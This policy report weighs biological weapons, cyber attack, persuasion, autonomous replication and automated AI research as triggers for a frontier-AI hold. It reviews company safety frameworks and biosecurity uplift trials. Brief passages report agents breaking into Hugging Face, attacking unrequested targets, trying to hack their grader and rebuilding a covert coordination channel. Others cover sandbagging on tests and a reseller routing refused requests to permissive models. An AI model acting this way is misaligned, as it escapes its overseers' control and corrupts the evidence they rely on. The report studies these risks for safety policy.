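# Which dangerous capability should set the stopping point for frontier AI

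## What does it mean for a capability to set the stopping point?

A hold is an agreed stop to making frontier AI more capable, during which people keep using the models they already have. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Any plan for a hold needs a stopping trigger, which is the ability or measurement whose appearance starts the hold. If developers stop at an early trigger, they avoid building the more dangerous models, but everyone else has weaker AI for medicine, science and defence for as long as the hold lasts. A later trigger allows a higher usable capability, meaning what people can do with the models that exist when the hold begins, but developers first have to build, test and probably release models that could do much more harm.

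Stopping too early can also waste the hold, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so safety researchers had little to study. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Amodei has an interest here. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace its chief executive wants to set, and doubts that the industry should police itself. But Amodei's interest doesn't affect whether he is right about timing.

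The proposals that company leaders made in the autumn of 2026 do not go as far as a hold. Amodei's "pacing" means slower training with outside checks, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Their colleague Jakub Pachocki comes closest to proposing a hold. David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) quotes him suggesting a first limit that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, though somebody would still have to decide where to set that limit.

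### The five candidates

The biological weapons capability is a model's ability to stand in for an expert adviser, so that many more people could make and release a dangerous pathogen. The worry is uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other means available.

Cyber attack is the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI reserves its top level for a model that can do this across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

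Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe and do. OpenAI's first safety framework, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, set the top level for persuasion at content that could make almost anyone act on a belief they would otherwise have good reason to resist.

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to obtain money and computers, copy itself onto them and keep running without human help.

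Automating AI research means having AI do the work of the people who build AI. It is usually called recursive self-improvement when each generation of AI builds a better successor. The danger is partly indirect, since faster research could produce all the other dangerous capabilities in quick succession.

### Capability, compute and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of a dangerous ability, written down in advance, at which a developer or government must act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one where a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts stricter duties on providers of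 general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A risk threshold limits harm directly, measured by its likelihood and severity together. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider risk thresholds the most principled of these in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold for AI might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. This increase is hard to estimate because AI has little data and few well-understood ways to fail compared with aviation, as the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, notes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

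Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable. The company then maps how a model's abilities could lead to harm and works out at which ability the risk would exceed that limit. That ability becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding whether to train or release a model.

By contrast, developers can measure compute easily and forecast it early, but it is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. Better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold may miss some harmful models. It may also catch large models that are harmless. Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum would both use compute as a first filter, though a cap on compute remains an alternative to any capability trigger.

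Most companies have settled on capability thresholds as a workable compromise, but these thresholds are only a proxy for risk. How dangerous a capability is depends on who can access the model and what obstacles they face.

### If-then commitments

A threshold needs a rule for what happens when a model reaches it. Most company policies use an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place. Safeguards are measures that make a model less dangerous without stopping development, such as refusals, filters, monitoring or protection against theft.

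Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, set it out the next year in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The "tripwire" in his example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has this ability may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer who cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that this likely means pausing development once there are warning signs that the tripwire is near.

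So an if-then commitment does include a stop, but only as the last step, and it ends when the safeguards are ready. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes the company policies in the same order, with safeguards first and a stall in development only if they fall short. Karnofsky intended this order because he wanted companies to prepare for severe dangers without slowing the technology unnecessarily. He hoped that people who disagree about the future could accept the bargain. People who expect the dangerous ability to arrive soon get protections soon, while people who think it will never arrive give up little beyond the cost of running tests.

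Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its own in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds.

The early policies came closer to a real stop than the present ones do. OpenAI's first framework allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or lower after safeguards, so development had to halt if a model was still at "critical". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model at High, and also during development for a model at Critical. According to a 2025 analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had not yet specified what the Critical safeguards would be.

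Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic has presented the most demanding protections as recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It still commits to delay in two cases, both involving models that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

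Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument against stopping alone. It is much weaker against a hold, in which the leading developers stop together, unless some of them cheat or don't join.

OpenAI's model Astra illustrates how a threshold works in practice. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra had them. The company strengthened its safeguards and continued towards release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a slowdown along the way. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward)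 for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold pending evidence from smaller ones. But this was one company making time to build protections. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was also rewriting the safety framework itself, most of which dated from 2023.

A company's threshold marks the point at which the company thinks a model needs more protection. It is not a proposal to stop there. To turn it into a stopping trigger, someone has to show that more protection would not be enough. Whether this can be shown is a large part of what makes one trigger better than another.

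### Who causes the harm, and when it can start

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with a model's help, and loss of control is harm from a model acting against the wishes of those who run it. They need different remedies, since a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing about a model that has picked up goals of its own. According to Amodei, misuse depends on which safeguards developers install and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train the model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

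Biological weapons are mostly a misuse problem, and autonomous replication is mostly a loss-of-control problem. The other candidates involve both. A persuasive model could serve a propagandist or manipulate its own overseers. Cyber attack has already involved a loss of control. In the summer of 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small. For the automation of AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers address both problems by making a strong argument that no user, state-backed team or insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves.

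The Hugging Face breach happened before release, so a trigger also has to distinguish dangers that exist before release from those that begin with it. Ordinary users cannot misuse a model until they have access to it. But anyone who steals the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse, so part of the misuse danger exists as soon as the weights do. Loss of control does not depend on release either, because a model with tools and a way out of its environment can do damage during training, testing or use by the company's own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly treats three stages separately: containment during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misbehaviour after release.

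The two levels of OpenAI's framework follow roughly the same line. OpenAI defines High as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented new routes, which is why the duties at Critical begin during development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI went beyond particular thresholds and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a documented argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

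How early a hold must be triggered depends on whether the danger begins at release or in training. If it begins at release, developers can finish a model, test it, discover the ability and secure the model instead of releasing it. If it begins in training, a test on the finished model comes after the exposure, so the hold must be triggered by some earlier sign. Karnofsky's commitments can include a buffer for this, so that the duties begin when tests suggest the tripwire is near. It is hard to say how large the buffer should be, and Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold buffer from its policy in 2024 because the science of testing could not support a precise figure.

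### One model carries all five abilities

Developers train general frontier models rather than separate ones for biology and hacking, and a model's abilities rise together, though unevenly. Pachocki bases his proposal on this. He thinks surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress on compression, measured in practice by how well a model predicts text. He expects further transformative abilities as that measure improves, but writes that he does not know what they will be.

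A stop for one ability is a stop for all of them. Astra was a small example of this. The finding concerned cyber attack, but OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to every workload that involved the model, and a significant number of them stayed paused until staff could move them to safer environments. A hold would have a much larger effect. If the developers stop at a given level of cyber attack, they also stop at whatever level the same model has reached in biological help, research, medicine, and finding flaws so that defenders can fix them first.

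Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, or let trusted users past filters that block everyone else. These measures change who gets which ability, but they cannot supply a skill the model never developed. Karnofsky also warns in the Carnegie Endowment primer that a model that appears to lack a dangerous ability in tests may show it with different prompts, more fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) or better tools. People could therefore keep getting more out of existing models during a hold, and the agreement would have to settle whether fine-tuning a model counts as making it more capable.

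## What makes one capability a better stopping trigger than another?

AI companies published their first capability thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to supply some of the missing reasoning. He calls the thresholds tripwires and proposes five criteria for a good one.

A tripwire needs a plausible threat, meaning that society would face a new danger if a developer widely released a model with this ability and no special safeguards. The safeguards should also be hard to build, because if a quick, cheap fix exists, developers can apply it as soon as the danger looks at all likely and don't need to commit to it in advance. The potential damage has to be very high. Karnofsky looked for threats with some real chance of costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of costing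 more than $10 billion. The ability has to be described precisely enough to guide the design of a test. Finally, AI might plausibly gain the ability fairly soon. To avoid pure speculation, Karnofsky mostly considered things that some human experts can already do, and he imagined an AI that works like a remote employee, with no physical presence.

These criteria gave him six candidates:

- advising a non-expert well enough to produce and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
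- raising several moderately funded state weapons programmes to the level of a well-funded team of top experts
- making professional persuasion far cheaper for each person whose vote or behaviour changes
- raising a moderately funded state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
- doing the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or otherwise dramatically speeding up AI progress

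Karnofsky has no separate tripwire for autonomous replication. Autonomy is one of the four areas he searched, and he includes in it models that gather resources without human involvement, but his only tripwire in that area is the automation of AI research. He mentions planning, coordination and evasion of oversight as further possibilities, and thinks tests of long research projects would partly cover them.

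The case that damage would be very high is stronger for some of the six tripwires than for others. For weapons, he points to COVID-19, which cost trillions of dollars. He says the case is probably weaker for the two cyber tripwires, finds the damage from a manipulated election hard to quantify, and calls the worst outcomes of automated AI research speculative. He and his collaborators made only rough estimates, and he presents the list as a sketch for others to correct.

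Karnofsky also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, he later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. The financial interest is relevant because a method that starts by looking for safeguards suits companies that want to keep building. Still, he gives reasons for each tripwire, which the companies had not done, so readers can check them one at a time.

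### Limit evals

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with what he calls a limit eval, the hardest test of the ability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, researchers would recruit determined people with no relevant expertise and give them the model and basic laboratory equipment. The participants would attempt a safe task about as difficult as making a weapon, such as one using a pathogen that cannot spread between humans. A control group would attempt the same task with search engines and textbooks but no model.

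If the people with the model mostly succeed and the control group mostly fails, the developer has no harder test left to run. The model might still be less dangerous in the real world than in the laboratory, but Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability, and act on that.

Limit evals are expensive, so he also uses them to design cheaper tests. Any skill that the full task requires can be tested separately. A model that lacks the skill would fail the full task too, so a poor result is reassuring. A good result is much weaker evidence that the model could complete the full task, because it may still fail at another step.

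Researchers have since run something close to a limit eval. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. This result applies only to the models the participants used. Anthropic (2026), which has supported an extensive laboratory trial itself, reports that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Even a conclusive limit eval can therefore leave it unclear what current models can do.

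### OpenAI's five criteria

In its 2025 framework OpenAI set five conditions for the dangers it tracks most closely:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
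- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five of OpenAI's criteria. The company dropped persuasion because it did not fit them. OpenAI put autonomous replication in a lower class of "research categories" because it judged that its account of how the harm would occur was not yet mature enough.

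Both lists require a plausible path to harm, very high damage and an ability that testers can measure. The largest difference is that Karnofsky asks whether safeguards are hard to build, while OpenAI asks whether the harm is new and hard to reverse. Karnofsky also considers reversibility when he estimates damage. If AI made fraud much easier, he expects that banks would respond to the early cases by spending more on detection, perhaps using the same AI, before the losses grew too large. This kind of response isn't possible when the harm arrives all at once.

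Neither list is about when to stop. Karnofsky wrote his for if-then commitments, which put safeguards first. OpenAI's calls for the company to "halt further development" of a model at Critical, but only until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. With Astra, it paused only part of the work. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than that developer and judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

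So a capability can meet every criterion on both lists and still be a poor reason to stop. A stopping trigger needs a plausible threat, severe damage and a workable test, but it must also meet five other criteria, which follow from the drawbacks of a hold and what it can achieve.

### What a stop needs in addition

**A capability is a better stopping trigger if no lesser safeguard would be enough.** In principle, Karnofsky wants the expected damage a safeguard prevents to outweigh its downsides, including delays to useful applications. Stopping delays every application of every later model, so it is about the most burdensome safeguard there is. It makes sense only if nothing less burdensome would work, including measures outside AI. Karnofsky notes, for instance, that restrictions on DNA synthesis might contain much of the biological danger.

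Why a safeguard fails also matters. Anthropic says that the strongest protections in its old policy might be impossible without collective action. It cites a RAND report which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But developers who can agree on a hold could also agree to work on security together, and they may be able to build safeguards that one company could not build alone.

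A hold also leaves existing models in use, so it does not remove a dangerous ability they already have. It helps only if the next models would be more dangerous, or if developers stop before any model reaches the dangerous level.

**The danger exists before release.** If the danger begins only at release, keeping the model in-house is a much smaller sacrifice than a hold. For models rated High in biological and chemical ability, OpenAI requires protections against misuse before outside release. For models rated High in cyber ability, it also requires protections against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company, because a model able to get round monitoring and isolation could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. Thieves could take the weights before release, so how far a misuse danger meets this test also depends on the developer's security.

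**A good trigger appears early enough to act on.** Karnofsky wanted abilities that might arrive soon, but a stopping trigger also has to be an ability that no model has reached yet. Testers need time to detect and confirm it, and developers need time to stop. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical self-improvement comes too late for this. It requires a full generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in about four weeks, at a pace that lasts for several months. Developers who waited three months to confirm that pace would build about three new generations of models in the meantime.

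An agreement could save time by starting the hold when testers can no longer rule the ability out, rather than when they confirm it. With Astra, this would have saved 25 days, the time between OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and the company's final conclusion. The drawback of such a rule is false alarms. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high. It activated stronger protections as a precaution in May 2025. Under a "cannot rule it out" rule, development would have stopped around then, on evidence that was still ambiguous more than nine months later.

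An early sign also helps only if someone has to act on it. According to a timeline of the Hugging Face breach cited by CSIS, models in training were using shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat weeks before it. OpenAI found out when this caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their channel, and they later used it in the breach.

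**A better trigger has a test that is hard to game or redefine.** Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund say this created a perverse incentive not to declare it. Under a hold, a developer that reported a crossing would no longer fall behind, because its rivals would stop too. But it would still have a reason not to report one, because all the developers would lose the income from better models. Outsiders would therefore have to run the test, or at least be able to repeat it.

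Companies can also change the threshold itself. Anthropic's old policy set one at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic removed it and kept only a much higher one, at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Companies can change the safeguards too. In May 2025, the month it activated its stronger protections, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. These changes need not be in bad faith. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises in its policy that it won't follow. But by July 2026 Anthropic had already reached version 3.4 of the policy it rewrote in February, and several rival companies could not trust a hold based on a definition that one of them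 can revise every few weeks.

A model may also distort a test by sandbagging, which means performing worse in the test than in real use. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the abilities it studies. If OpenAI cannot find a way around the problem, it plans to assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. For a hold, the agreement would have to specify who makes that estimate.

**Enough usable capability exists below the line.** A stop for one ability stops all the others, so this test favours dangerous abilities that arrive late compared with the useful ones. That works against the need for an early sign. A candidate can do well on one test and badly on another, so each of the five candidates needs a separate judgement on each test, or 25 in all.

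| Candidate | No lesser safeguard is enough | Danger exists before release | Sign comes early enough | Hard to game or redefine | Enough usable capability below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | | | | | |
| Cyber attack | | | | | |
| Persuasion | | | | | |
| Autonomous replication | | | | | |
| Automation of AI research | | | | | |

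## Should help with biological weapons set the stop?

AI developers use two thresholds for biological weapons. A model reaches the known-weapons threshold when it can help people with modest training make and release an agent that others have made before. It reaches the new-weapons threshold when it can do the work of one of the few specialists able to design a new agent. Anthropic and OpenAI have treated their best models as past the known-weapons threshold since 2025 and have kept building. The questions are therefore whether they should have stopped then and whether developers should stop at the new-weapons threshold.

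### The wording of the thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, contains both thresholds. The known-weapons threshold, described above, covers models that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds".

A model reaches the new-weapons threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would let this team get all the way from design to release without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom the team would need if it had only 2023-era AI or none. The weapon would have to be able to cause an event about as bad as COVID-19 or worse.

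This wording is recent. In March 2025 Anthropic's higher threshold was a model that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Anthropic revised the new-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", and its list of changes gives no other explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that the revised threshold covers only the replacement of scarce experts. This is a fair objection. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents also "raise the ceiling" for experts, who can use them to try out far more designs. A weapons programme that already employs a leading specialist could therefore gain a lot from a model that doesn't cross Anthropic's threshold.

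OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar division. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process itself using connected equipment, without a person.

### What novices can do with a model

By early 2025, models were better than most experts at answering expert-level questions. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But this result is for the model alone, so it doesn't show whether an untrained person could get the same knowledge from the model and use it.

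Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could get biological knowledge from AI models. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems that involved no laboratory work, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had AI models, some had only the internet, and a group of ten alternated between the two. Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the participants could have got more out of them.

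The largest laboratory trial, the one CSIS describes, had a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Everyone had the internet, and a random half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Of the people with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

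The models may still have helped a little. People who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but it probably rules out a tripling.

Little more can be concluded from the trial, because so few people finished. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the outcome. The forecasters expected 27% of the people with models to succeed and 12% of the others. At the success rates that actually occurred, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would also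 have to do.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to identify a cause of the result other than a lack of hands-on skill. Some people had taken the result as proof that this lack of skill protects society from amateurs. One task began with a planning step that participants could do entirely at a computer, and the models frequently gave wrong advice. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as getting this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them went on to try something that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded at the practical work.

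Rodriguez and colleagues, at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial today might well show more uplift, but nobody seems to have published one.

Other researchers also doubt that inexperience is much of a barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) points to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. That example is an analogy rather than a measurement, and growing a virus is different work from making an explosive. However, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models had become better at biology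 questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

So models clearly help novices with written tasks. In laboratory work, the 2025 models helped them modestly at best, and the effect of the 2026 models is unknown.

### What trained scientists can do with a model

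The new-weapons threshold is about people who already have training, and there is less evidence on them. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested them. But in a written trial that Anthropic ran in 2026 with 33 PhD-level biologists, those with a model produced much better protocols than those with only the internet (average scores of 0.64 and 0.37), though no plan was fully workable.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights that few experts in the world could provide. The biologists' median score was 2, which means help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The panels were so small and divided that adding or removing one reviewer could change the overall result.

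Anthropic also ran an exercise close to what the threshold describes, but with a defensive task. Five teams, each with a PhD biologist and an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

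Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the new-weapons threshold. It found the model weak at original ideas and strategic judgement, and prone to mistakes that only an expert would catch. The June 2026 decision on the earlier Mythos 5 had been harder. Anthropic called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the decision depends on labour-intensive tests. Such tests are slow to repeat and hard for outsiders to run.

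### What happened at the known-weapons threshold

Anthropic activated stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3, as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One reason was that the company had found notable uplift in its own trials, in which novices planned how to acquire a weapon. The central protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block dangerous exchanges. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways past the filters, looks for signs of misuse and guards the model's weights against theft. OpenAI took similar steps in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution.

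Neither company stopped. If this threshold had been a stopping trigger, the hold would have frozen AI at roughly the level of Opus 4, which was one of the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues. With no filters and eight weeks of practice, the people who could use it did not complete the work significantly more often than people who had only the internet. The trial could have missed a modest effect. Even so, giving up every later model would have been a very large sacrifice to guard against an ability this hard to detect.

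### The case for stopping there anyway

People who would have stopped can reply that the harm is too large to wait for proof. An infectious agent spreads by itself, and whoever releases it cannot recall it. If AI makes many more people capable of trying, even a small chance of success for each of them matters. This is a good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive, but whether to impose a hold depends on how well the alternatives work.

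Filters are the main alternative to a stop, and people get past them. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But only 11% of them used Opus 4, so this is weak evidence about the stronger filters released with it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides better evidence. It describes five cases of scientists who got around the company's access controls and used Claude for research that could also serve a weapons programme. Anthropic does not allege that they meant harm. In one case, filters on the company's stronger models limited a researcher working on a dangerous virus to two of its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another, if Claude would refuse a request, a reseller's platform sent it to another company's more permissive model.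 Anthropic banned the operator, who was back within days.

Developers also make mistakes. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

Most of these failures happen because some companies don't filter, or because a company filters one channel but overlooks another. Developers who could agree on a hold should also be able to agree on common filters. During a hold, they would still have to run and repair those filters on the models already in use.

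Open-weight models are harder to safeguard because anyone can download the weights, remove the refusals with a little further training, and run the model in private. Nobody can filter those conversations or recall the copies. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so an ability that Anthropic or OpenAI keeps behind filters this year may be freely available next year, however well those companies protect their own models.

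This is the best argument for an early hold, but it works only if the open-weight developers join. If they do, they could instead promise not to publish the weights of any model past the threshold, which would give up far less than ending all progress. If they don't join, they will eventually cross the threshold on their own. A hold would then help only by slowing them down, since they learn partly from the methods and outputs of frontier models. Nobody has a good estimate of how much time that would gain.

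### Other ways to contain the danger

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Unlike a filter, this protection remains when a model's weights are public, because users can't extract information the model never learned. But they can supply the missing documents themselves or connect the model to a search engine. Leaving material out should also work better for known weapons, which depend on particular facts, than for new ones, which depend on general research skill.

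Companies that make DNA to order provide another barrier, because they can check what customers are asking for, whichever AI model the customers used. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, warns that this screening and the federal rules on risky research have gaps, and that AI companies' safeguards are voluntary. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 could design around some screening checks, but not reliably, and the company doubts that the test reflects what would work in reality. A hold would give governments more time to fix the screening, though they could fix it without one.

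For known weapons, protecting a model against theft matters less than protecting it against jailbreaks. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (one trick that reliably defeats the filters) is more likely to cause this than stolen weights.

All these measures have drawbacks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model, as Mowshowitz noted in his review. That is a nuisance for biologists, but a small one compared with giving up every future model. None of the measures is reliable alone, but an attacker has to get past several. *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (ScholarPeer, 2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. The analysis concludes that cutting off information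 and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state, which other countries have to deter.

The known-weapons threshold is therefore a poor trigger for stopping. The danger depends mainly on who can use the model and what materials they can buy, and safeguards can address both directly. It is also too late to use this threshold, since developers already treat their current models as having passed it.

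### Is the new-weapons threshold a better trigger?

Several considerations favor stopping at this threshold. By Anthropic's assessment, no model had reached it when Mythos 5.1 came out, and stopping there would leave people with much more capable AI than stopping in 2025 would have. The usual safeguards are also weaker against the people this threshold concerns.

Filters work less well here. In the last two of Anthropic's five cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly for medical purposes. The filters let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons. A new painkiller and a new poison can start from the same research, and a filter cannot detect which one the user intends to make. Anthropic adds that sophisticated actors know how to exploit this, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably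 have active weapons programmes.

Anthropic would offer the strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted. This is another control on access, and it should work against anyone who can reach the model only through official channels, but a state could try to steal the weights. For models past this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at level 4 on a RAND scale, which means withstanding most standard operations by the leading state hackers. It promises less for itself, committing to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses and to advising policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. Crossing the new-weapons threshold would not by itself oblige the company to stop, since its promises to delay cover only the automation of AI research.

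The two thresholds compare as follows on the five tests for a stopping trigger:

| Threshold | No lesser safeguard is enough | Danger exists before release | Sign comes early enough | Hard to game or redefine | Enough usable capability below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | No: controls on access and materials address most of it | Little | No: developers have treated models as past it since 2025 | Partly: outsiders can repeat the quick tests, but these no longer settle the matter | No: about the level of mid-2025 |
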